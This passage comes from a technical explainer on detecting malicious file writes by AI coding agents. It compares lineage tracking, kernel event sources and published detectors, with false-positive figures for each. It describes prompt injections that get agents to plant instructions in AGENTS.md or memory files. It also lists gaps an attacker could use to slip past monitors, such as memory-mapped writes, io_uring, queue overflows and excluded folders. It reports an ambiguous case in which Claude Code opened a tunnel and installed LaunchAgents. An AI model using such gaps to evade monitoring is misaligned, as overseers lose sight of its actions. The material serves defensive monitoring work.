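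The main weakness is that no event in the equation turns a 1 back into a 0, so marks can only spread. A backup program that reads one marked file becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. When the agent exits, the exit rule as written also marks the shell from which the developer launched it, and every later command in that terminal inherits the mark.

Cui and colleagues chose to err in this direction so that a short-lived helper process would not break the chain. They acknowledge that this can produce false links when the parent never used the child's output, and that when an orphaned process exits, its mark may pass to a system process such as systemd. If systemd then passed the mark to everything it started, the mark would soon mean little. They do not measure how far marks spread on a machine in normal use, and I would want that figure before relying on the file and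 exit rules for alerts.

Agent-Warden can store the marks in two ways. Warden-Hash keeps process marks in a table indexed by process number, which works on kernels that lack newer eBPF storage features. It has to delete old entries itself and handle reused numbers carefully. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file. The kernel discards the mark along with the record, so a new process that reuses an old number doesn't get the old process's mark. All threads in a process share one mark, which also avoids the thread problem.

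### A test with a known answer

To test Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a task designed to produce this chain of events: the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, a separate command renamed the file, and a monitoring script that the agent had not started used `cat` to print the renamed file's contents. In the run they plot, a delayed read of this kind came tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended.

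Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of storage method and processor type (x86-64 and ARM64). The researchers knew the chain in advance and checked every graph against it by hand. The result shows that the software applies its rules reliably to this sequence. It is not a detection rate, because the test did not vary the attack and included no harmless runs on which to count false positives. Even for this sequence, a true success rate of about 90 percent could produce 30 successes in 30 runs.

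On the same task, Langfuse recorded the agent's own activity, including prompts and model calls that Agent-Warden does not collect. But it did not connect the file to the program that later read it. The monitoring script was not set up to report to Langfuse, and Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can link programs that pass a shared trace ID between them.

The overhead was low in a synthetic job that repeated process creation, file reads and writes, and renames 1,000 times. On ARM64, each storage method added 3.5 percent to the running time. On x86-64, Warden-Hash added 0.2 percent and Warden-Local 1.1 percent, less than the variation between rounds. These figures are far below ExecWeave's, but the jobs, machines and amount of data collected all differ, so they aren't a fair comparison of event-driven tracking and snapshots.

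An attacker who knew about the monitor could exploit several of its limits. Agent-Warden does not detect changes that a program makes to a file by mapping it into memory, or operations through `io_uring`, a Linux interface that lets programs submit file operations in batches. A script that used either method to change `.bashrc` would leave the file unmarked. The rules also don't cover data that passes between programs through pipes or sockets.

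File marks also disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel drops the inode from memory to free space. If the developer shuts down the laptop after the install and opens a terminal the next morning, the malicious line in `.bashrc` will still run, but the mark that tied it to the agent will be gone.

### Linking a write to the prompt behind it

A mark showing only that a process descends from the agent does not identify which request led to a write. AgentLoupe, a system by Bao and colleagues, reads the agent's messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and gives each new prompt its own number. Child processes inherit the number, and files and network connections can carry it to other processes.

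This also helps contain the spread. When an agent session reads a marked `AGENTS.md` and the user then enters a new prompt, AgentLoupe assigns a new number and records a link to the old one. The two chains stay separate, but an investigator can still trace one to the other.

Bao and colleagues tested the system on two staged attacks. In the cron attack, the label on the script let them trace the later shell and its network connection back to the original request. In the other attack, one session added an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, and a later session followed it and ran a harmless test command. The label on the file connected the two sessions, although they shared no parent process. The system slowed three Claude Code tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent.

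Two successful cases are weak evidence of reliability in ordinary use, where many programs read and write the same files. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels create a false link or miss a real one.

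## Recording file create and write events

Besides marking the agent's descendants, the monitor needs a record of each change to a file and the process that made it. Operating systems offer several interfaces that supply such records, but some don't identify the process, and several cover only some of the ways a file can change.

### Seven ways to change a file

Programs change files through at least seven operations. The last column of this table gives the event that each one produces in inotify, a Linux interface for file notifications, according to the *inotify(7)* manual page.

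| Operation | Usual system call | Effect | inotify event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | `open` with the create flag | A new file appears | `IN_CREATE` |
| Overwrite | `write` | New bytes replace old ones | `IN_MODIFY` |
| Append | `write`, after `open` with the append flag | New bytes follow the old ones | `IN_MODIFY` |
| Truncate | `truncate` | The file loses some or all of its contents | `IN_MODIFY` |
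| Rename over | `rename` | Another file takes over the name | `IN_MOVED_FROM`, `IN_MOVED_TO` |
| Delete | `unlink` | The name disappears | `IN_DELETE` |
| Change permissions | `chmod` | Different users may read or write the file | `IN_ATTRIB` |

A monitor that subscribes only to creation events, like Elastic's name-matching rule on Linux, would miss both of process 103's appends. One that subscribes only to modification events would miss a change to `AGENTS.md` if a program saved it by renaming a temporary copy over the original. The monitor would record the write to the temporary file but nothing about `AGENTS.md`, because no process wrote to a file of that name.

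Chen and colleagues count permission changes as attacks on self-state, even though these changes leave a file's contents alone. If the agent can no longer read its memory file, its software may treat the file as missing and carry on with defaults.

Their test set gives an idea of how much a narrow definition can leave out. Of its 55 attack runs, 20 consist of changes to permissions or file names, including deletions. Detectors that score the size and timing of writes could classify only 23 runs, because the others had no write with usable size data. The researchers chose the mix to cover the possibilities, so it doesn't show how often real attackers use each operation.

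A "write" event can mean only that a process opened a file for writing. When an administrator tells auditd, the standard Linux audit service, to watch a file for writes, auditd checks the flags a process uses to open the file. It doesn't log each `write` call because that would create too many log entries. The resulting record shows that process 103 opened `.bashrc` for writing, but not whether it wrote anything there.

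Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, searched the research literature for monitoring tools and found auditd in 13 papers, more than any other tool. They compared its events with those of CamFlow, a research system that hooks into the kernel's security checks. auditd covered creating, opening, writing and deleting files, while CamFlow added memory mappings but covered fewer directory operations. They conclude that no single tool covers everything a security monitor needs. Neither tool's list includes renaming, truncating or changing permissions. auditd can log those calls if it has a rule for them, so its list probably omits them because of how researchers usually configure it.

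### Eight event sources compared

Linux provides inotify and the more capable fanotify (*fanotify(7)*). macOS offers FSEvents, which reports changes in chosen folders, and Endpoint Security, an interface for security products. On Windows, the usual choices are Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs process and file activity, and Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), a general tracing facility.

| Source | What it reports | Names the writing process? | Notification or permission events | How events get lost |
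|---|---|---|---|---|
| inotify | All seven operations, for chosen files and folders | No | Notification | Queue overflow; merging of identical events |
| fanotify | The same operations, also for a whole mount or filesystem | Yes, by process or thread ID | Both | Queue overflow; merging of events from one process |
| auditd | The system calls and files its rules name | Yes, with the parent's ID | Notification | Full backlog in the kernel |
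| eBPF | Whatever kernel events its author attaches a program to | Yes | Notification; some programs can also refuse an operation | Full buffer between kernel and monitor |
| FSEvents | Paths that changed, by folder or by file | No | Notification | Merging; drops, which a flag reports |
| Endpoint Security | All seven operations | Yes, with a description of the process | Both, but only notification for the write itself | Monitor too slow for the kernel |
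| Sysmon | Files that a process creates or overwrites; deletions if configured | Yes, with an ID that never repeats | Notification, apart from optional rules that block certain files | Heavy load; filters in its configuration |
| ETW | Creating, writing, renaming, deleting and other operations | Yes | Notification | Full buffers |

Fanotify reports creation, deletion and rename events only on Linux 5.1 or later. Apart from identifying the process, its main advantage over inotify is that a monitor can mark a whole filesystem. An inotify watch on a folder doesn't cover its subfolders, so the monitor has to add a watch for every new one. A package install creates folders quickly, so a new folder may already contain files that produced no event by the time the monitor adds its watch. The inotify manual suggests scanning each new folder right after adding the watch.

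On macOS, Apple's *es_event_type_t* lists authorization events (Apple's term for permission events) for creating, opening, renaming, truncating and deleting files and for changing their permissions. Writing data and closing a file produce only notifications. According to Apple's *es_event_close_t*, the close notification includes a flag for whether the file has been modified, so a monitor can subscribe to closes and get one record per changed file instead of one per `write` call. The nearest equivalent in fanotify shows only that a program closed a file it had opened for writing. But Endpoint Security is harder to adopt, because Apple requires the monitoring product to have a special permission called an entitlement.

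Sysmon logs a file-creation event when a process creates or overwrites a file, but normally not when it appends a line to an existing one. ETW reports individual writes, but in large numbers, and the monitor has to match each one to a file name from a separate event.

### Joining a file event to the process tree

An event source that omits the writer's process ID can't support process-tree monitoring by itself, because the monitor has nothing to look up in its table. An inotify event, for example, contains the watch it belongs to, the type of change, a number for pairing renames and, for files in a watched folder, the file name. The monitor can use this to report that `.bashrc` changed, but not which process changed it.

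Wong and Chen's ExecWeave links a file event to an agent or a tool only through an observed process, and otherwise leaves its author unknown. They argue that a false attribution can do more damage than explicitly marking the author as unknown, which seems right for a record that someone may later use to assign blame.

With fanotify, the join for the write to `.bashrc` works as follows:

1. The monitor reads an event that contains the type of change, a reference to the file and the process ID 103.
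2. It looks up 103 in its table, including processes that have recently exited, and checks that the times fit.
3. It finds the mark and copies the lineage 103, 102, 101, 100 into the record.
4. It resolves the file reference to a path.
5. If it has no entry for the process, it keeps the event as unattributed for a short time and tries again.

The time check is difficult because fanotify's basic event has no timestamp. The monitor can record only when it read the event, and process 103 may have exited by then. fanotify can attach a pidfd, a handle to one particular process, which guards against reused process numbers. But the kernel creates the pidfd when the monitor reads the event, so if the process has already terminated, the monitor gets an error value instead. The monitor therefore still needs its history of exited processes.

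The monitor should also leave off an option, documented in *fanotify_init(2)*, that reports thread IDs instead of process IDs.

The fifth step is needed because events from different sources can arrive out of order. If forks come through eBPF and file changes through fanotify, they wait in separate queues, and the monitor may receive the write by process 103 before the fork that created that process. Endpoint Security largely avoids this by supplying both kinds of event. Apple's *es_message_t* identifies the process and thread responsible for each event, and Apple's *Event Types* includes a fork event that identifies the child.

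Chen and colleagues ran inotify, fanotify, auditd, eBPF and Sysdig's capture tool at once, more sources than anyone else discussed here, because no single source supplied all the identities their detectors needed. Their software merged the records from all but inotify into one graph of processes and files. They kept inotify separate as an independent check on the order of events and on overflows. Inotify suits this role even though it doesn't report process IDs. If it reports a change to `AGENTS.md` that is missing from the graph, the monitor has missed something.

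Before testing any detector, the researchers tested the recording itself. They wrote, renamed, deleted and changed permissions on four kinds of self-state file, and all 16 combinations appeared in the graph. In the 236 harmless runs of the main study, no source reported a dropped event, and the software found a path for every file reference that counted. These figures partly reflect selection, because the researchers excluded any run with a drop. Each virtual machine also made only one recording at a time. The test shows that Linux can record these operations and tie them to a process, but not how often a busy laptop would lose one.

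### From an open file to a path

A `write` call includes a file descriptor but not a path. Process 103 might write to descriptor 3, but that number can refer to a different file in each process.

A monitor can recover the path by following each `open` call and recording which descriptor number the file received, as Sysdig's software does. It must also follow every copy and close of the descriptor, and it needs another way to find the path if the process opened the file before monitoring began. Alternatively, the monitor can get the path from the kernel. In its standard mode, fanotify attaches an open descriptor for the changed file to the event, and the monitor gets the path by reading the link with that descriptor's number under `/proc/self/fd/`.

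Programs often use relative paths, which identify a file only when combined with the process's current folder. npm runs an install script inside the package's own folder, so process 103 might open `../../AGENTS.md`. If the current folder is `/home/dev/app/node_modules/helper`, that path refers to `/home/dev/app/AGENTS.md`.

Links separate the name that a program uses from the file that changes:

- With a symbolic link, a monitor that stored only the path in the `open` call would repeat the mistake Wiz found in approval prompts. It is worth storing both paths, since the requested one may help to explain what the program was trying to do.
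- A hard link is a second name for the same file, with equal standing. An inotify watch on the file itself reports changes through any of its names, but a watch on a folder misses changes that a program makes through a name outside that folder.

Renames are hard to track because the path can change between the event and the moment the monitor reads it. inotify reports a rename as two events with a shared number, and other events can come between them. If the file moves out of the watched folders, the event for its new location never arrives. A watch on a single file also stays with that file even if another file takes its name. If `AGENTS.md` is replaced this way, the watch no longer covers the file the agent will read, so watching the folder is safer.

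Containers complicate paths further because each has its own view of the filesystem. If a container mounts the host's project folder, `/home/dev/app`, as `/work`, a program inside it that changes `/work/AGENTS.md` changes `/home/dev/app/AGENTS.md` on the host. But the container's `/root/.bashrc` is normally a different file from the host's `/root/.bashrc`. A monitor that compares bare paths with a list of sensitive host files would miss the change to `AGENTS.md` and raise a false alert when a program changes the container's `.bashrc`. The record should therefore identify the container, and also the file's device and inode number, which don't depend on the name the program used.

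Even without containers, an administrator can mount the same folder at two places. According to the fanotify manual, a monitor that marks one mount gets no events for changes that programs make through the other. Marking the filesystem instead covers both.

### Lost events and coverage gaps

inotify and fanotify hold events in a queue until the monitor reads them, and the kernel drops new events once the queue is full. Before Linux 5.13, fanotify's normal limit was 16,384 events. Administrators can now change it. If events arrive at a rate of *a* per second and the monitor reads *r* per second, a queue with room for *Q* events fills after *Q*/(*a* − *r*) seconds. An install that produces 10,000 events a second, with a monitor that handles 6,000, would fill the old queue in about four seconds. These rates are only an illustration, but large installs do unpack tens of thousands of files, so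 the busiest moments for the monitor may coincide with the moments when a malicious package runs.

When a queue overflows, the kernel adds an event that reports the overflow but not the contents of the missing events. The example program in the fanotify manual ignores this event, which is fine for a demonstration but would be a serious mistake in a security tool. A monitor with administrator privileges can remove the queue's size limit, at the risk of using a lot of kernel memory. Otherwise, it can respond to an overflow by rescanning the sensitive files and comparing their hashes with earlier ones. This would reveal that `.bashrc` had changed, but the monitor could no longer link the change to process 103.

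Endpoint Security numbers its messages. According to documentation quoted in a developer's post on Apple's forum, *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, a gap in the numbers means that the kernel generated more events than the monitor could handle.

inotify combines identical consecutive events if the monitor hasn't yet read the earlier one, and fanotify may merge consecutive events when the same process changes the same file. A hundred small writes can therefore leave one record. The record still shows the change, so merging hardly matters when checking whether process 103 changed `.bashrc`, but it makes the number of recorded writes unreliable as evidence. Wong and Chen also draw repeated operations on a file as a single link in their graph, but they keep a count.

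Some changes produce no write event. A program can map a file into memory and then change the file by changing that memory, without calling `write`. Databases and other ordinary software do this for speed. According to the inotify and fanotify manuals, neither interface reports such changes. macOS offers partial evidence of them, because Endpoint Security reports the mapping itself. Its close event can also carry a flag that some process had the file mapped as writable at some point, according to *EventClose*, a docs.rs page for a programming library for Apple's interface. The flag shows only that a change was possible.

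Monitors that log system calls can also miss asynchronous writes made through `io_uring`, because there may be no separate `write` call to log. A monitor that attaches deeper in the kernel, where all these routes meet, can cover more of them.

inotify and fanotify also miss changes that other computers make to files in network folders, such as a shared `AGENTS.md`, because they report only what programs on the same machine do. Periodic hash comparison can catch changes made by any of these routes, though perhaps much later.

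### The record of the install script's two writes

For each file, process 103 mainly calls `open`, `write` and `close`. inotify would report these as an open, a modification and a close, without identifying the process. fanotify would also report the process ID, 103. After matching the events to the process tree and resolving the paths, the monitor can store one record per file. All the values here are invented.

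| Field | Write to the start-up file | Write to the project's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Time recorded | 14:02:07.318 | 14:02:07.321 |
| Operation | Append to an existing file | Append to an existing file |
| Path in the `open` call | `/home/dev/.bashrc` | `../../AGENTS.md` |
| Resolved path | `/home/dev/.bashrc` | `/home/dev/app/AGENTS.md` |
| Device and inode | 259:2, 131204 | 259:2, 408817 |
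| Size before and after | 3,526 and 3,594 bytes | 1,210 and 1,342 bytes |
| Process | 103, `node`, started 14:02:07.290 | 103, `node`, started 14:02:07.290 |
| Lineage | 103, 102, 101, 100 (agent) | 103, 102, 101, 100 (agent) |
| User | `dev` | `dev` |
| Container | None | None |
| Outcome | Success | Success |
| Overflow reported | No | No |

The monitor has to track several of these fields itself. A basic fanotify event doesn't include the file's size, for example, so the monitor has to store the old size and look up the new one, as Chen and colleagues' collector does. The event doesn't include the added text either. The monitor could read the file after the event, but another process might have changed it again by then.

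A harmless package could produce almost the same record for `.bashrc`. Many legitimate installers add a line to that file so that the shell can find a new command, and they would also run as `node`, under the same user and with the same lineage.

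## Deciding which writes are signs of compromise

Given a record like the ones for process 103, a detector must either raise an alert or stay silent. The main methods use lists of sensitive paths, comparisons of file contents, unusual sequences of system calls, lineage graphs, or statistics on the size and timing of writes. Chen and colleagues tried versions of all of them on one agent, and none caught a wide range of attacks with few false alerts.

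### Lists of sensitive paths

The simplest detector is a list of important files, usually with a condition on which program may change them. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025), a rule of this kind, covers the configuration folders of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and several other AI tools. An attacker who edits these files can add a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that gives the agent extra tools. The agent software then runs the attacker's commands the next time it starts.

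The rule raises an alert when three things are true:

1. A process modifies or overwrites a file.
2. The path matches the list and none of the exclusions.
3. The process has not modified such files within a set period of recent history.

The third condition keeps the rule usable because Cursor often rewrites its own settings. After the first time, a write by Cursor no longer counts as unusual, but a write by an unknown script still does.

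Even so, the exclusions have grown quickly. In February 2026 the rule excluded lock files and a few GitHub Copilot files. Version 10 excludes 13 file extensions and 21 folder patterns, including caches, session records and everything under `node_modules`, where npm puts packages. Elastic still labels the rule's noise as medium, and warns that git, go and npm can trigger it just by downloading a project that contains a `.claude` folder.

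Each exclusion probably removes real false alerts, but it also gives an attacker somewhere to write unnoticed. For example, version 10 excludes Claude Code's plugin folder, although plugins can add commands and hooks to the agent. The rule also lists files with "mcp" in their path under VS Code's extensions folder, but then excludes the whole folder, so the first entry has no effect.

The rule would miss both of process 103's writes. Elastic offers it only for macOS and Windows, and neither `.bashrc` nor an `AGENTS.md` in the project's main folder is on the list. On any system, it would also miss a package that creates a new configuration file, because the query matches only modifications and overwrites. The condition on unusual processes is also weak against scripts, since many legitimate tools run under `node`.

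### Contents, call sequences and statistics

Integrity comparison, as in AIDE, flags any change to a listed file, so it can't distinguish an attacker's edit from the agent's own.

Sequence time-delay embedding (STIDE) uses behaviour to detect compromise instead. It slides a six-call window along the record of each process's system calls. During training it stores every distinct sequence of six, and afterwards it raises an alert at any sequence not stored, because an attacker's code should make a familiar program issue calls in an unfamiliar order. This method works better for a server that repeats the same few tasks all day than for an agent.

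The statistical method asks whether a write has an unusual size or comes at an unusual time. Chen and colleagues score each write as

score = max( |*δ* − *μ*ₛ| / *σ*ₛ , |*q* − *μ*ₜ| / *σ*ₜ )

where *δ* is the change in the file's size and *q* is the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind to the same file. The means *μ* and standard deviations *σ* come from harmless runs. The researchers put a floor under *σ*ₛ, so that a file whose changes are always nearly the same size doesn't set off an alert over a byte or two. A score of 2 or more raises an alert.

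Process 103 added 132 bytes to `AGENTS.md`. If harmless additions to that file average 150 bytes with a standard deviation of 50, the size term is |132 − 150| / 50 = 0.36, far below the threshold. The attacker could add between 50 and 250 bytes without the size term reaching 2, which is enough room for a malicious sentence. In a configuration file, changing `false` to `true` alters the size by only one byte.

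### Graphs of processes and files

Other detectors look at how events connect. They draw processes and files as points in a graph, with a link for each event, and learn what the graph looks like in normal use. Agent-Warden builds such a graph, but Cui and colleagues deliberately designed the system to record links without interpreting them as threats.

Published graph detectors often get near-perfect scores, mostly on recordings of staged attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Two 2026 studies give reasons to distrust those scores.

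Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (*How Far Should We Need to Go*, 2026) ran five detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. When ordinary activity kept changing, three had false-positive rates above 23 percent with no attack present. These rates are per process or file, so a single run could produce many false alerts.

The detectors also did poorly on average against two real attacks, one that mined cryptocurrency and one that stole information. Their average scores were 61 and 57 percent on a measure (the area under the curve) where random guessing gives 50 percent, though the best detector scored above 90 percent on both.

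One reason is that real machines are less repetitive than staged ones. In the DARPA data, over 96 percent of processes had more than four-fifths of their events in the training data. Xiao and colleagues examined a real machine where this was true of only about 65 percent of processes, and about 20 percent had no events in the training data at all. They cut false positives from about 25 percent to about 10 percent, but that is still a lot of alerts. Agents probably make the problem worse, since their work is even less repetitive.

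*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026), the other study, examined how the scores are produced. On one DARPA dataset, only 7 of the 994 alarms raised by a detector called ThreaTrace fell on processes or files that its own answer key marks as part of the attack, yet its reported precision, the share of alarms counted as correct, is 0.938.

The difference comes from the scoring. ThreaTrace's scorer counts a malicious item as found if an alarm falls within two links of it, and ignores false alarms within that distance of a malicious item. The 0.938 is therefore not a share of the alarms.

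Seven correct alarms out of 994 is worse than chance. ThreaTrace's answer key labels 3.6 percent of all items malicious, so 994 random picks would include about 36 malicious ones. Another project, Orthrus, has a much shorter answer key that labels only 46 items malicious. Nine of the alarms fall on those items, about 70 times as many as chance would give. Moon and colleagues don't say which key is right, so the detector could be useless or fairly good.

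They also found that four of the nine implementations they inspected used the test's attack labels to choose a model version or a threshold. A company has no such labels when it sets up a detector, so it should expect worse results than the published ones.

Thresholds set only from harmless data can also be fragile. A common rule is to raise an alert for any score above the highest score in the harmless data reserved for calibration. If that data contains *N* items and future harmless items resemble it, each new harmless item has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of a false alert. In one case, using less calibration data with the same detector raised the median number of false alerts from 2 to 464.

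### Nine detectors on the same agent

None of those graph tests involved an AI agent, but Chen and colleagues tested detectors on a small agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps its memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. The agent did coding, research questions, system operations and general office tasks. They recorded every run with the five event sources described earlier, and gave each detector the input it was designed for.

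The researchers used 176 harmless runs to teach the detectors what normal activity looks like, and held back another 60 to count false positives. For those 60, the agent did 20 tasks three times each. In 32 of the 60 runs, it changed its self-state as part of the work.

In 35 of the 55 attack runs, the researchers put malicious text in a user message, a file or a tool's output, and the agent wrote it into its self-state. In the other 20, they directly carried out an operation such as a deletion or a permission change under the agent's user account. This is a fair test of detectors because a compromised agent could do the same, but these 20 runs don't show that a prompt injection would get the agent to do it.

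Falco, a tool that checks system calls against rules, ran a rule written for this test. The rule raised an alert if the agent's user account or a descendant process changed a self-state file. This comes close to combining process ancestry with sensitive paths, which neither of the two Elastic rules discussed earlier does.

| Detector | What sets off an alert | Attack runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
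|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A change to self-state by the agent's account or a descendant | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A new sequence of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | A process and file graph far from the normal ones | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing, one profile for all work | A score of 2 or more | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
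| Size and timing, one profile per kind of work | A score of 2 or more | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | A high score from a model trained on attacks | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | The same | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a sum of small trees | The same | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE's 32 false positives are the 32 harmless runs in which the agent changed its self-state. Its false-positive rate therefore measures how often the agent updates its own files, which depends on the type of work. Across the harmless sessions, only 15 percent of coding sessions changed any self-state, while operations sessions changed about two self-state files on average. A company that uses agents only for coding would see a far lower false-positive rate from AIDE than the one in the table.

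STIDE flagged every attack, but it also flagged 26 of the 28 harmless runs that didn't touch self-state, so an alert from it is very weak evidence of an attack.

CART has one of the two lowest false-positive rates, at 5 percent. But CART and the other four detectors that use size and timing could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. Chen and colleagues exclude the other 32 from the detection rate because the method isn't defined for them. Someone relying on CART alone would still have missed those 32, and would have caught 15 of the 55 attacks, or 27 percent.

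The last three detectors in the table also had the advantage of being trained on other attacks from the same collection, which real defenders may lack. They may therefore do worse on a new kind of attack.

The samples are small, and the three runs of each task resemble one another. Chen and colleagues put the 95 percent interval for Falco's false-positive rate at 20 to 48 percent. For CART, the intervals are 0 to 13 percent for the false-positive rate and 42 to 90 percent for the detection rate. They tested one agent on Linux, with tasks they chose for contrast rather than to represent typical users. The trade-off between broad and selective detectors is probably real, since it appears across very different methods, but the individual rates could change a lot in another setting.

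### Identifying the writer doesn't reveal the motive

Chen and colleagues tested separately whether lineage reduces false positives. They paired each of 21 attacks in which the agent had written malicious text into its self-state with a clean run that had the same task, starting files, tools and model settings. The only difference was the malicious text.

The monitor identified the changed file and traced the write to the agent in all 21 attacks and all 21 clean runs. This is very useful to an investigator who needs to know which process changed a file, but a detector cannot use it to tell attacks from clean runs.

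Tracing the malicious text to its source didn't distinguish attacks from clean runs either. In 13 pairs, the text or its harmless counterpart arrived in a file, so the monitor could look for a chain from reading that file to writing self-state. It found the chain in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 clean runs. In the other 8 pairs, the text arrived in a message or over the network, so there was no file read to record.

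There is a formal reason for this. Let *x* be a write, π(*x*) the features that the detector receives, and *D* the rule that turns features into a verdict. If an attacker's write *a* and a legitimate write *b* have the same features, then

π(*a*) = π(*b*), so *D*(π(*a*)) = *D*(π(*b*))

Suppose a developer asks the agent to note a coding convention, and it appends 132 bytes to `AGENTS.md`. In another session, the agent reads a doctored web page and appends 132 bytes of malicious instructions to the same file. If the detector receives only the process, path, operation and size, it must flag both writes or neither, whatever its threshold. Similarly, the study's write barriers that stopped every tested change also stopped approved updates.

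The argument applies only to writes that match on every feature the detector receives. A detector with more information, such as the added text or the user's request, could tell some of these pairs apart. Chen and colleagues don't claim that all attacks look like legitimate updates, or that a monitor can never read the added text.

The malicious package in the four-process example is a somewhat easier case, though the 55 attacks didn't include one like it. Process 103 is an install script two levels below the agent's shell, so its lineage differs from that of an agent updating its own notes. A detector could use that difference, but it would still have to distinguish process 103 from harmless install scripts, many of which edit `.bashrc`. Fewer probably have a reason to edit `AGENTS.md`, which would make that write the better signal, but neither the study nor Elastic's rules include a count.

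### How rare attacks swamp the alerts

Most alerts can be false simply because attacks are rare, as the earlier example of 1,000 daily runs showed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick people.

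For an agent monitor, let *p* be the share of runs under attack, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are true:

share of true alerts = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With Falco's results, *T* is 43/55, or 78 percent, and *F* is 21/60, or 35 percent. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, then 1,000 runs produce on average:

- 0.78 true alerts (1 × 0.78)
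- about 350 false alerts (999 × 0.35)

About one in 450 alerts is true. At five minutes each, an analyst would need 29 hours to review the 350 false alerts.

The rates come from the small test above, and one attack per 1,000 runs is only an assumption. The share of alerts that are real rises to 0.44 percent at the most favourable ends of Falco's two confidence intervals and falls to 0.14 percent at the least favourable ends, so at this attack rate nearly all the alerts are false either way. With CART's rates the share would be about 1.3 percent, if every attack were of the kind CART can assess. With STIDE's it would be 0.1 percent, the same as picking runs at random.

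At Falco's detection rate, half of the alerts would be true only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.08 percent, or one false alert in roughly 1,300 harmless runs. A test with 60 harmless runs couldn't confirm a rate that low. Confirming it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,800 independent harmless runs, even if none of them produced a false alert.

Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to single audit records, using an imagined site with a million records a day and two intrusions. He concluded that the false-alarm rate had to be about one in 100,000 for most alarms to be real. He also thought that an officer who kept getting false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm. He notes that burglars know this and prefer to defeat an alarm in the daytime, when the staff expect false alarms.

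Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the base-rate problem remains and that researchers still have no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. Elastic's ancestry rule, which requires two different detections, is one practical response, but two detections triggered by the same package install are not independent evidence.

### Adding the model's messages

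The records described so far contain no reason for a write. The agent's exchange with the model may contain one, and AgentSight tries to use it. The system, by Zheng and colleagues, reads the messages outside their encrypted form and matches them to system events using three signals:

- Lineage: the process descends from the agent.
- Timing: the event follows a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
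- Arguments: a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in a later system call.

A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, then reads the combined trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

In the four-process example, all three signals would link the model's reply to the shell that starts the install. If the download takes more than half a second, the writes by process 103 fall outside the time window, and the reply mentions neither `.bashrc` nor `AGENTS.md`, so only lineage would connect them to the agent. The second model might flag the write to `AGENTS.md`, since a request to add a library gives no reason to edit that file. But the reply also omits nearly every harmless file that an install writes, so a file's absence from the reply is weak evidence of compromise by itself.

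Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection, the README attack described in the first section. The system recorded 521 events and merged them into 37 for the second model to read. The model reported an attack with high confidence, on the grounds that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

The result is promising but comes from a single case, and the researchers report no false-positive rate. The attack read a file and sent it away, so the test doesn't show how well the method judges harmful writes. The second model also reads text that the attacker may have written, so an attacker could try to mislead it in the same way as the first, which the test didn't cover.

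Recording the events slows the agent only slightly. In three Claude Code tasks, each run three times with and without AgentSight, the average slowdown was 2.9 percent, ranging from 0.4 percent for compiling a project to 4.9 percent for writing code. The second model adds delay and cost, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a key challenge. They run the analysis in the background to reduce its effect on the agent.

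### A case that stayed open

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a Mac on which Claude Code had done several things that an intruder might do. Elastic sells the product that recorded the events and chose to publish this case, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are. The case is useful mainly because Elastic didn't claim to have solved it.

The recorded events establish the following:

- On 21 July, the utility `cat` wrote to a `MEMORY.md` file in Claude Code's project memory.
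- On 23 July, shells that Claude Code had started logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and retrieved figures on spending.
- The session opened a tunnel through Cloudflare, which made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet.
- It also installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically, to keep the tunnel and a program that checked it running.

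Sessions in this period used an option that let Claude Code act with fewer approval prompts.

An attacker who wanted lasting access could have done all of this, but so could a developer who asked Claude Code to put a private dashboard online and keep it there. The tunnel services had a poor reputation in one security database, but developers also use them for ordinary work. The write to `MEMORY.md` looked odd because it came from `cat` rather than Claude Code itself. However, an agent that updates its notes through a shell command would produce the same record.

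Elastic's rule for persistence through AI tools flagged the LaunchAgents, and other rules flagged the network connections, but no single rule covered the whole sequence. A single alert can also be misleading. On the same machine, a command printed Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store, which looks like theft but is documented as normal behaviour for Claude Code.

Elastic recommends keeping such alerts even when a trusted agent is the parent process, and recording both explanations if the evidence supports both. That is sensible for LaunchAgents and tunnels, which are serious if malicious and should be much rarer than ordinary file writes. Elastic's account doesn't include the session's prompts. They might have shown that someone asked for a public dashboard, but an intruder using the developer's account could have typed the same request.

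Two separate searches led Elastic's analysts to the machine, and both reached it on 23 July, two days after the write to `MEMORY.md`.

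## Why the alert comes after the write

Two days is a long delay, but even a monitor that reacted within a millisecond would normally have detected the write to `MEMORY.md` only after it finished. Most monitors record the outcome of a write, which is available only once the write ends.

### One write, from the call to the response

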